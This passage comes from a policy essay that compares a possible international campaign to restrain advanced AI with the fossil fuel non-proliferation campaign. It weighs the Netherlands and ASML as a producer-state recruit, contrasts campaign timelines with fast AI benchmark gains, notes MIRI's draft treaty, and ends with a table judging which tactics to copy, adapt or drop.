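The Netherlands may be the strongest candidate to play Colombia's role. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands signed both of this autumn's main statements on frontier AI, and its diplomats have already run a meeting of this kind as co-hosts of the Santa Marta conference. Canada is another possible leader. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that advisers at a closed meeting in Ottawa wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to shape guardrails because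 some feared that the United States was not a "good-faith actor". But Canada controls less of what developers need.

The Netherlands would bring the coalition much more than Colombia brought the fossil fuel bloc, because nobody could replace ASML's machines for years, whereas other exporters could replace Colombia's coal within months. The Netherlands would also give up more. ASML had sales of about €28 billion in 2024, and the United States could retaliate because the machines contain American parts. Even if the Dutch stopped every shipment, developers would keep training models on existing chips, so the effect would take years to build up.

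Another risk is that a Dutch prime minister's promise might last no longer than Petro's did, since cabinets fell in both 2023 and 2025. None of these governments has called for a halt, and matching them to roles in the fossil fuel campaign is speculation. But the comparison suggests that the AI equivalent of Colombia, a producer country, is worth approaching first. Colombia joined the fossil fuel campaign more than three years after its launch.

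### Seventy-four months and eight months

The fossil fuel campaign launched on 25 September 2020, and its first government joined nearly 24 months later. Anadolu Ajansı reported on 18 November 2026, almost 74 months after the launch, that a thirtieth country had joined, but the bloc still has no negotiating mandate.

AI models can change greatly in a fraction of that time. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test in March 2026, people could solve every task and frontier models scored under 1%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The fossil fuel campaign had a letter from Nobel laureates and the backing of a handful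 of cities eight months after its own launch.

The fossil fuel timetable looks too slow for AI, though the comparison is crude because it uses test scores as a stand-in for danger and the number of supporters as a stand-in for restraint. Even the landmine ban took 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing, after years of campaigning.

An AI campaign has a head start because MIRI already has a full draft treaty, though no governments back it. The fossil fuel bloc has thirty governments but has deliberately held off writing a treaty. With MIRI's draft, an AI campaign could approach cities, experts, ministers and chip-making states at the same time. It should also ask willing governments for steps that take effect before a treaty does, such as common purchasing rules or limits on exporting chip-making equipment. These would be weaker than a global cap, but governments could introduce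 them in months.

| Choice | What it did for the fossil fuel campaign | What made it work | Does that hold for advanced AI? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing a treaty's name | Won press coverage and suggested a precedent | A fresh comparison and a timely anniversary | No: the comparison is common, and could sound like a plan to exclude poorer states | Drop |
| One short demand | Gave councils and presidents the same thing to support | New mines and wells stay easy to recognise | Partly: technical limits go out of date | Adapt: fixed demand, adjustable thresholds |
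| Core team and broad committee | Connected paid staff to existing groups | Partners with their own members and causes | Mostly: the groups exist but are poorly connected | Copy, and publish the donors |
| Local and expert support before states | Helped with funding and credibility | Time and broad scientific agreement | Partly: famous supporters, but little time or consensus | Adapt: approach states at the same time |
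| Most harmed states lead | Gave the demand moral authority | Visible damage, little blame and diplomatic experience | No: no state has suffered the gravest feared harm | Adapt: let the most dependent states lead |
| Regional declaration | Gave six governments a common position | Shared interests, with the large producer absent | Partly: the EU has market power, but most regions are divided | Adapt: declare as customers |
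| Recruiting a producer | Showed that a country with something to lose could join | A declining market and a willing president | Partly: demand is growing, but a few states control key inputs | Adapt: recruit a chip-supply state early, and seek a law |
| Venue without a veto | Gave willing states a way to proceed without large producers | Members able to act without the holdouts | Partly: members would need to use trade as well | Copy, with trade measures |
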